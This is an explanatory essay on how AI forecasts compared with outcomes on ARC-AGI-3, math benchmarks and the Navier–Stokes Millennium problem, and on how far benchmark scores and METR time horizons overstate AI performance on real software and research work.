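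*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of the test aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers choose puzzles partly because current machines fail at them, machines will score low at launch even if they are better than people at most other puzzles. A low score at launch shows a real difference between machines and people, but not how common such differences are.

gus1365199 defends the new versions against the charge that ARC's designers keep raising the standard. The essay compares them to the astronomers who predicted where Neptune would be, because each version says in advance what machines lack and gives them a way to prove it wrong. The designers' expectation that people would keep their lead in solving games with few actions fits this description, since they published the evidence against it themselves.

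### One model, two very different scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with unfamiliar games. Players must work out each game's rules and goal, and they are scored on how many actions they need compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

| When (2026) | Model | Software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
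| March | Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 13.3% (public games) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | With OpenAI's memory settings | 38.3% (public games) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's memory settings | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.5 score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July scores are from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, and the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores are for public games, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

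The software around a model determines what information it keeps. With ARC Prize's standard software, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories, so it can build on earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard software and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The runs with OpenAI's settings also cost less. This suggests that Astra could work out the games fairly easily and that its main difficulty with the standard software was keeping track of what it had learned.

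The right score to use depends on what a forecaster was predicting. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which also allows fair comparisons between companies. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their last move without writing notes. The better measure is 99.9% for a forecast about what machines can do, since the memory software is part of the machine, and 62.7% for a forecast about the model alone.

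Even the lower score may be higher than a typical person's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The average is this low partly because the baseline for each level uses only people who completed it, so anyone who gave up scores below it. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but it based the estimate on ARC Prize's records of play.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike many real tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also acknowledges that models can overfit to a fixed puzzle set, adapting too closely to that one test, as developers produce training data aimed at it. Overfitting may explain some of the progress on the first two versions.

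### How long the gaps lasted

| Test and date passed | Stricter target | Definitional gap |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 2016 | Beat top players in ordinary games | None |
| Go, 2016 | Have no weakness an amateur can exploit | Over 8 years (still exploitable in 2024) |
| Winograd challenge, 2019 | Reliable common sense | Over 2 years (still missing in 2022) |
| School problems, by 2024 | Solve new problems of the same kind | Close to zero for leading models |
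| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | Near-human level on ARC-AGI-2 | A little over a year |
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | Human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | 21 months, with OpenAI's memory settings |

Only Go is clear evidence of a lasting gap between the milestone and what forecasters meant, and only for those who meant an unbeatable program. The Winograd challenge is evidence of a gap of at least a few years, but it's hard to tell when that gap closed because there is no agreed test for common sense. For school problems and the ARC puzzles, the evidence points to short gaps, which matter less. For example, if a forecaster expected machines to match people at solving unfamiliar puzzles by 2035, it makes little difference whether they did so in 2024 or 2026.

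Differences in effort may explain part of the contrast between Go and ARC. Large companies compete for ARC scores, while few people would gain much from making a Go program harder to trick. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues rule out that someone with more computing power could find and fix enough of KataGo's weaknesses to make attacks impractical.

The Go researchers also used a much harsher method. GSM1k and each version of ARC are fixed sets of questions, but an adversary keeps searching until it finds an attack that works. KataGo did well against every attack its developers had prepared it for, but still lost to new ones. Similarly, high scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that Astra can handle games of that kind, but not how it would do against someone searching for games it cannot solve. This matters much more for forecasts about work such as computer security, where opponents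 look for weaknesses, than for forecasts about tasks in which nobody is trying to make the machine fail.

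## Mathematics, from exam problems to famous open problems

ARC's designers had to invent each harder version of their test, but mathematics already had problems of increasing difficulty: school competition questions, olympiad proofs, research-level problems with known answers, and famous problems that nobody had solved. Forecasters recorded dates or probabilities for all four before AI succeeded at them. The results show how much longer AI took to solve the harder problems a forecaster might have meant.

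### The MATH benchmark

MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A model gets credit if its final answer matches the official one, so it does not have to prove anything. The best model scored 6.9% when the benchmark came out in 2021. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score in each of the next four years. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

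On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It scored 50.3% on the benchmark, roughly what the forecasters had predicted for three years later. To get this score, Minerva attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer. With one attempt per problem it scored about 34%, still more than twice the forecast for 2022. The forecasters had predicted scores on this specific benchmark, so they were wrong about the test itself.

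The 2022 forecasting tournament ran from June to October, mostly after Minerva's result. Even so, superforecasters gave the score that models later reached on MATH only a 9.3% chance, and domain experts gave it 21.4%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

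### Olympiad gold

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and the cutoff for a gold medal in July 2025 was 35 out of 42. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 by solving the first five problems but not the sixth.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Whether it happened in 2025 depends on how strictly one defines an AI gold medal. The best-known definition was the IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of researchers proposed in 2019. It required proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and developers had to release their code before the contest.

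The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary English and neither company released its code, so neither result met the Grand Challenge. Other developers soon met parts of it. Harmonic announced Lean proofs of the same five problems later that July. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and reported gold-level results on the 2025 problems, which were public by then.

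Metaculus forecasters had treated these conditions as separate milestones. Early in July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) showed a forecast of January 2026 for gold by a publicly available language model and June 2026 for gold by open-source AI. Forecasters by then expected gold fairly soon, so the large surprise was for people who had made their forecasts in 2022.

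The most carefully recorded individual forecasts came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. In a February 2022 post, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance of an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and put Yudkowsky's estimate at more than 16%. If the July results count, Christiano's Brier score is above 0.84 and Yudkowsky's is below 0.71, where lower is better. However, Christiano referred to the conditions of the Grand Challenge in his post. He mentioned the time limits, which both systems met, but did not settle whether the proofs had to be in Lean or the code had to be public.

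Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem. Under a rule fixed in advance, that would have been the sixth problem in 2025. His forecast was right. The post is unusually useful because Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He therefore saw the Olympiad as evidence of broader ability, but did not assume that a machine would need that ability to win gold.

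### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each has an answer that a computer can check, so a model can score well without writing a proof. Models solved less than 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in November 2024.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and others who make forecasts every month. The writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

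The forecasters in Epoch AI's review, a different group, had expected 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The same score can be over a year early or on time, depending on the forecast. Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that, when a score is low, going from 10% to 20% can take about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%.

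Todd's review found similar errors outside mathematics. Most panel members expected that by the end of 2026 AI would do software tasks that take people three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. These results come from one period of unusually fast progress, so they don't show that the same groups will keep making the same errors.

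FrontierMath results call for caution because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI kept some back. Famous open problems don't have this weakness, because they have no existing solution to leak.

### Forecasts for a famous open problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by the start of 2026.

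*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question was when AI could solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", with a Millennium Prize problem as an example. The pooled forecast was 27 years, or about 2050, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks. Proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals came second, at 22 years. Both questions used the 2016 survey's definition of "feasible".

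AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, from December 2024. The median forecast for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd. The forecast may have moved later even though language models had improved a great deal between surveys, but part of the change could come from how the answers were combined.

Metaculus forecasters expected a solution sooner. In November 2025, their median date for the next solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, whether by a human or a machine, was September 2031. They gave a 38% chance that AI would find it (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, copy of the page).

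Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. He expected machines to pass the test well before they had the broader ability, which is the opposite of a bridging assumption. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would make this sort of progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

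About two weeks before the first solution, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* still described the remaining prize problems as out of AI's reach. OpenAI's Astra model had failed to solve them, but Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, thought more computing power could change that.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

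∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time. The first equation is Newton's second law applied to a fluid. Its left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and its right side gives the causes, which are internal friction (νΔu, where ν is the viscosity), pressure differences (−∇p), and any outside force f, such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out.

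The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The term (u·∇)u can concentrate motion in a smaller and smaller space, while friction spreads it out. If friction is too weak to prevent the concentration, the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Scientific American compares it to a tiny tornado suddenly forming in a cup of coffee. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer described them.

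A proof either way would have little practical use and would not transform weather prediction. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and forecasters already know from experience where their fluid simulations work and where they don't.

### Option C

The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, which can be solved by proving any one of four options. Options A and B require a proof that a smooth flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force. Options C and D require a proof that a flow can break down, and the prover may choose a smooth outside force. A and C concern fluid in unlimited space, while B and D concern a flow that repeats in every direction.

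Options A and C could both be true, because fluids might always stay smooth without an outside force but break down under a carefully chosen one. An answer to the official problem could therefore leave open what happens without a force.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of options C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, reaches unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

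Finding *some* force that produces a blowup is easy. One can choose any flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over the force. But that force will usually become infinite too, and option C requires it to stay smooth. The agents had to find a flow in which the other terms grow without limit and still nearly cancel.

Their flow is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes thinner relative to its height as it shrinks. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) describes its size and speed in terms of s, the time left before the blowup, and h, a positive number below 1/100. The radius shrinks like s^(1/2), the height shrinks like s^(1/2 − h), and the speed grows no faster than s^(−1/2 − h). Each time s falls by a factor of 100, the radius falls by a factor of 10 and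 the speed can rise by a factor of slightly more than 10.

These figures also show how the energy can stay finite. Kinetic energy in the vortex is proportional to its volume times its speed squared. The volume shrinks like s^(3/2 − h) and the speed squared grows no faster than s^(−1 − 2h), so the energy is at most proportional to s^(1/2 − 3h). Since h is small, that exponent is positive, and the energy in the vortex falls to zero as the speed becomes infinite.

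The vortex must join the slower fluid around it, which leaves a mismatch in the ring between them. According to OpenAI's manuscript, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the force needed to make up for the mismatch would become infinite. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), a more readable account of the proof, explains that small, rapid pulses in the fluid carry momentum, and their average effect cancels the mismatch. Repeated corrections leave a force that stays smooth up to the blowup.

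### Whether OpenAI solved the wrong problem

Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepted that "The Clay Problem is settled" but said that the main problem for the equations remained open. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force. They wanted to know whether it could blow up through its own motion, without a force designed to make it do so.

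The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years on the approach that includes a force. Córdoba told Howlett that including one "makes complete sense", because every known fluid is subject to some force. Martínez-Zoroa agreed that most other groups were studying the case without one.

The official statement has included both the version without a force, as options A and B, and the version with a force since 2000. Silvestre was therefore not raising the standard after a machine had succeeded, and OpenAI had not invented an easier target. The definitional gap came from the wording of the problem, 26 years before a machine used it.

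Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin and colleagues proved that its construction could not work without the force. Their theorem covers any flow that, like OpenAI's vortex, has a small core perfectly symmetrical about its central axis and whose average around that axis obeys the limits on size and speed given above.

The proof depends on the difference between a smooth function and an analytic one. A smooth function can be zero in one region and start to rise in the next, whereas an analytic function's values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, while a force of zero is analytic.

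If the force is analytic, so is the velocity at each moment before the blowup. Perfect symmetry in the core then extends to the whole surrounding region. Constantin and colleagues show that a flow with this much symmetry, and with those limits on its size and speed, stays smooth. The flow therefore would not blow up without the force.

Howlett concludes that OpenAI's method could never answer the question mathematicians cared about most. That is fair for the method, but the theorem does not rule out a different kind of blowup. It briefly made it look more plausible that fluids can blow up *only* with an outside force, which would be strange.

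### A proof without the force

On 20 November 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, released a proof of blowup with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says they used AI heavily and produced a Lean version of the proof. They used numerical calculation to find an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao calls this one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work.

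The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which an internal AI model had produced entirely in Lean. The generalized hypothesis includes the original, another Millennium Prize problem, which Metaculus forecasters had expected to be solved in December 2059, 33 years later. Anyone who thinks the optional force in the Navier–Stokes problem let OpenAI win on a technicality can use the Riemann hypothesis instead and get the same date, 20 November.

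### How much the gap changes the forecast

If F is the 2024 survey's median of about 2054, R is 8 September 2026 and C is 20 November 2026, the apparent earliness is about 28 years and the definitional gap is 73 days, or 0.2 years. The real earliness is therefore still about 28 years, or about 24 years using the 2023 survey's forecast of about 2050.

This assumes that the researchers meant the problem without a force. Most of them were probably thinking of a famous problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, and would not have known about options A to D. For those researchers, OpenAI's proof was enough and there is no gap. The survey's definition of "feasible" could also put the milestone up to a year earlier.

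A later date for C would make little difference. Tao writes that the proof without a force still needs a professional write-up, and *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the proof's main numerical calculation had not yet been released. If C were dated to the end of 2027 to allow for a polished paper, the gap would be about 1.3 years and the real earliness would still be more than 26 years.

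Some mathematicians wanted more than a correct proof. On 3 September Tao warned that a solution mainly generated by AI might spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel reported mathematicians saying that the proof had taught them little (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). If a forecaster meant that AI would advance human understanding of fluids, C came later than the proof. Lei and Ren's account suggests that people had begun to learn from the proof by November.

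The harder tests followed the easier ones at shorter and shorter intervals:

| Test | Date met | Time since the test above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH | June 2022 | – |
| Olympiad gold level | July 2025 | About 3 years |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | September 2026 | About 14 months |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | November 2026 | 73 days |

The difference between a milestone's wording and what forecasters meant by it therefore matters much more for the easier tests. Steinhardt's forecasters expected AI to score 50% on MATH by June 2025, and it reached that score three years early. A forecaster who meant that AI would write olympiad proofs by then was almost exactly right, because that happened in July 2025, while one who meant that AI would solve famous open problems was more than a year too optimistic. No similar reinterpretation of the Millennium forecast comes close to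 closing its 28-year gap.

### How much the machines did alone

The main remaining dispute is over what it means for *AI* to solve a problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but also as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

By OpenAI's own account, staff directed the agents by choosing the problems and giving different groups different versions of each. About 100 agents showed, in roughly 50 hours, that the related Euler equations (which leave out friction) can blow up without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others, including the group that found the proof. Staff chose what to share, but OpenAI says the mathematical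 ideas in their prompts came from the agents.

The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which matters because the general approach was not new. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed the idea of designing a force to cause a blowup. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes how, on 7 September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had used this idea, with AI, to get a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI says it started its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. But OpenAI could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

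| Result | Version of the problem | Who directed the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8 September | Navier–Stokes with a force | Staff chose problems and passed ideas between groups of agents |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | Navier–Stokes without a force | Two mathematicians who used AI heavily |
| Alpöge, 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician who used an internal AI model |

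A strict reader could require a machine to solve the full Navier–Stokes problem alone. The September proof comes closer to being done by a machine alone, and the November proof meets the condition about the force. Neither proof clearly meets both requirements, so on that reading C has not arrived and the gap is already longer than 73 days.

The survey item, as Grace and colleagues summarize it, sets no limit on human help, but Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently. It also requires a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance that this would happen before 2030.

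Publication alone could take a year or more, but that delay would not reflect a limit on what machines can do. Independence is a real difference in ability, but the question's title does not define it. Someone always has to choose a problem and start the program, and a strict judge could also object to the prompts that OpenAI's staff wrote along the way. If a system meets both conditions by the end of 2028, the Metaculus forecast will have been seven years too late, and the 2024 survey's forecast about 25 years too late.

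## Whether high scores carried over to practical work

Most benchmarks stand in for useful work, such as fixing software or running experiments. Proving a famous conjecture is an exception because a correct proof is itself what mathematicians wanted, so passing the test is nearly the same as having the ability.

Useful work can lag behind a high score for three reasons. The model may lack an ability that the work requires but the test doesn't measure. It may have the ability but fail too often for anyone to rely on it. Or it may be good enough, but companies, customers and regulators take years to adopt it. Missing ability and low reliability make a milestone narrower than forecasters meant, so they add to the definitional gap, but slow adoption adds to it only if the forecast was about adoption.

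### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. Epoch AI explains that the model receives the problem report and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code. Automatic tests then check that the change fixes the problem without breaking anything that worked before.

Automatic tests can score a model's code without anyone reading it. In a real project, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied how much these two standards differ. In 2025 it reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code for 18 difficult tasks, for which the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of its code ready to merge.

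For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 problems and 47 human changes that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

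The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the scores from automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which a developer could tidy up. They rejected others for breaking something else or not fixing the problem. Even when METR counted every change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were only about half as high as the automatic ones.

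The automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular fix, so a different but correct fix can fail. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, so the tests' errors mostly raised the models' scores.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do much better.

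The study shows that a forecaster who took the score literally could overestimate how many solutions maintainers would accept. If METR's average difference of about 24 points applied to the best model at the end of 2025, which scored 80.9%, maintainers would have accepted its solutions to about 57% of the problems. That difference would add one year to the definitional gap if acceptance improved by 24 points a year, and more if it improved more slowly.

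Another METR study found an even larger difference between scores and usefulness. In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The developers knew their projects very well, so the tools may have helped other programmers more.

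### The length of task a model can complete

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. As Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, puts it, the 50% horizon is the human completion time of tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. The curve can be written as

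success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

The horizon depends heavily on how often the model has to succeed. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures make b about 0.8. If the same curve continued to higher success rates, GPT-5's horizon would be under four minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. Gary Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether the curve continues this way.

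Horizons have grown faster than even specialists expected. On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours by early March, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

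Critics doubt that these figures measure practical ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's task descriptions are public and that many of the tasks are computer security puzzles or machine learning exercises. Developers could lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on similar tasks, without making it better at other work.

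The time people need for a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so METR's figures are not necessarily too high.

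*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They seem to lack these abilities, which matter for research because someone has to decide which questions are worth asking.

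### Real tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its own researchers' AI agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
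| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone. They may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, and may also have begun to delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of it. The outcomes are also estimates. For an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

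The agents failed because they lacked ability and reliability, not because adoption was slow. OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily, and the median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

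In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it announced that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, OpenAI met the goal on time. But it also reported that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed human intervention. Anyone who expected an intern that could usually finish a day's work alone would not have counted the goal as met.

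### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how far benchmarks overstate AI's performance on real work. He starts with models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. He converts these scores into estimated METR horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, and compares them with the horizons for work inside each company. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google.

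Naam's ratio of benchmark to internal horizons depends heavily on which benchmark figure he uses. For the best model on 1 September, his conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose every task in the lower band takes 2.8 hours and every task in the upper band takes 5.7 hours, the middle of each band on a scale of doublings. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two points gives these internal horizons:

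| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. Both figures are uncertain, because OpenAI's two bands contain no tasks nearly that short and the curve may have a different shape for such tasks.

The gap with the benchmark is smaller at 50% success. If METR's working week means 40 hours at 50% success, it is about 18 times the internal horizon. Naam also argues that AI performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks imply. The rough figures support this at 80% success, where the internal horizon barely grew, but much less so at 50%, where it doubled about every five months.

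Naam's article has an addendum on three objections: that ECI may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The objection about ECI is reasonable, because converting a general score into a time adds error. But that error cannot explain most of the difference, because METR's own figure is also many times the internal figure.

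Anthropic may well be ahead, but outsiders can't verify this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, so this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

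Impossible tasks could make an agent's time horizon much shorter on internal work than on METR's tasks. METR can leave out tasks that nobody could do, but real researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out not to work. If 10% of internal tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall (0.80/0.90 = 0.89). On a curve as steep as OpenAI's October one, that alone would cut the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length.

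People's familiarity with the work probably explains more of the difference. METR mostly times people who are new to the code, while an estimate for an internal task may assume a researcher who already knows it. In METR's 2025 paper introducing the time horizon, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that counts as ten hours on the benchmark might therefore take an experienced employee one hour. Part of the difference would then come from how people measure time rather than from what AI can do.

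Even if Naam's ratios are right, the gap is much smaller when measured in years, because horizons have grown so quickly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks in August 2025. By the rough calculation above, agents reached about the same level on OpenAI's real tasks in October 2026, about 14 months later. At 80% success, OpenAI's o3 model had a benchmark horizon of 20 minutes when it came out in April 2025. Eighteen months later, the figure for OpenAI's real tasks was still only 12 to 16 minutes, so that delay was already longer and had not ended.

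These delays could grow for longer tasks if performance on real work keeps improving more slowly. Some forecasters already allow for this. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will be good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that this would take an 80% horizon of one year on METR's benchmark, down from three years. A horizon of a week or a month would therefore not mean that the ability he was forecasting had arrived early.

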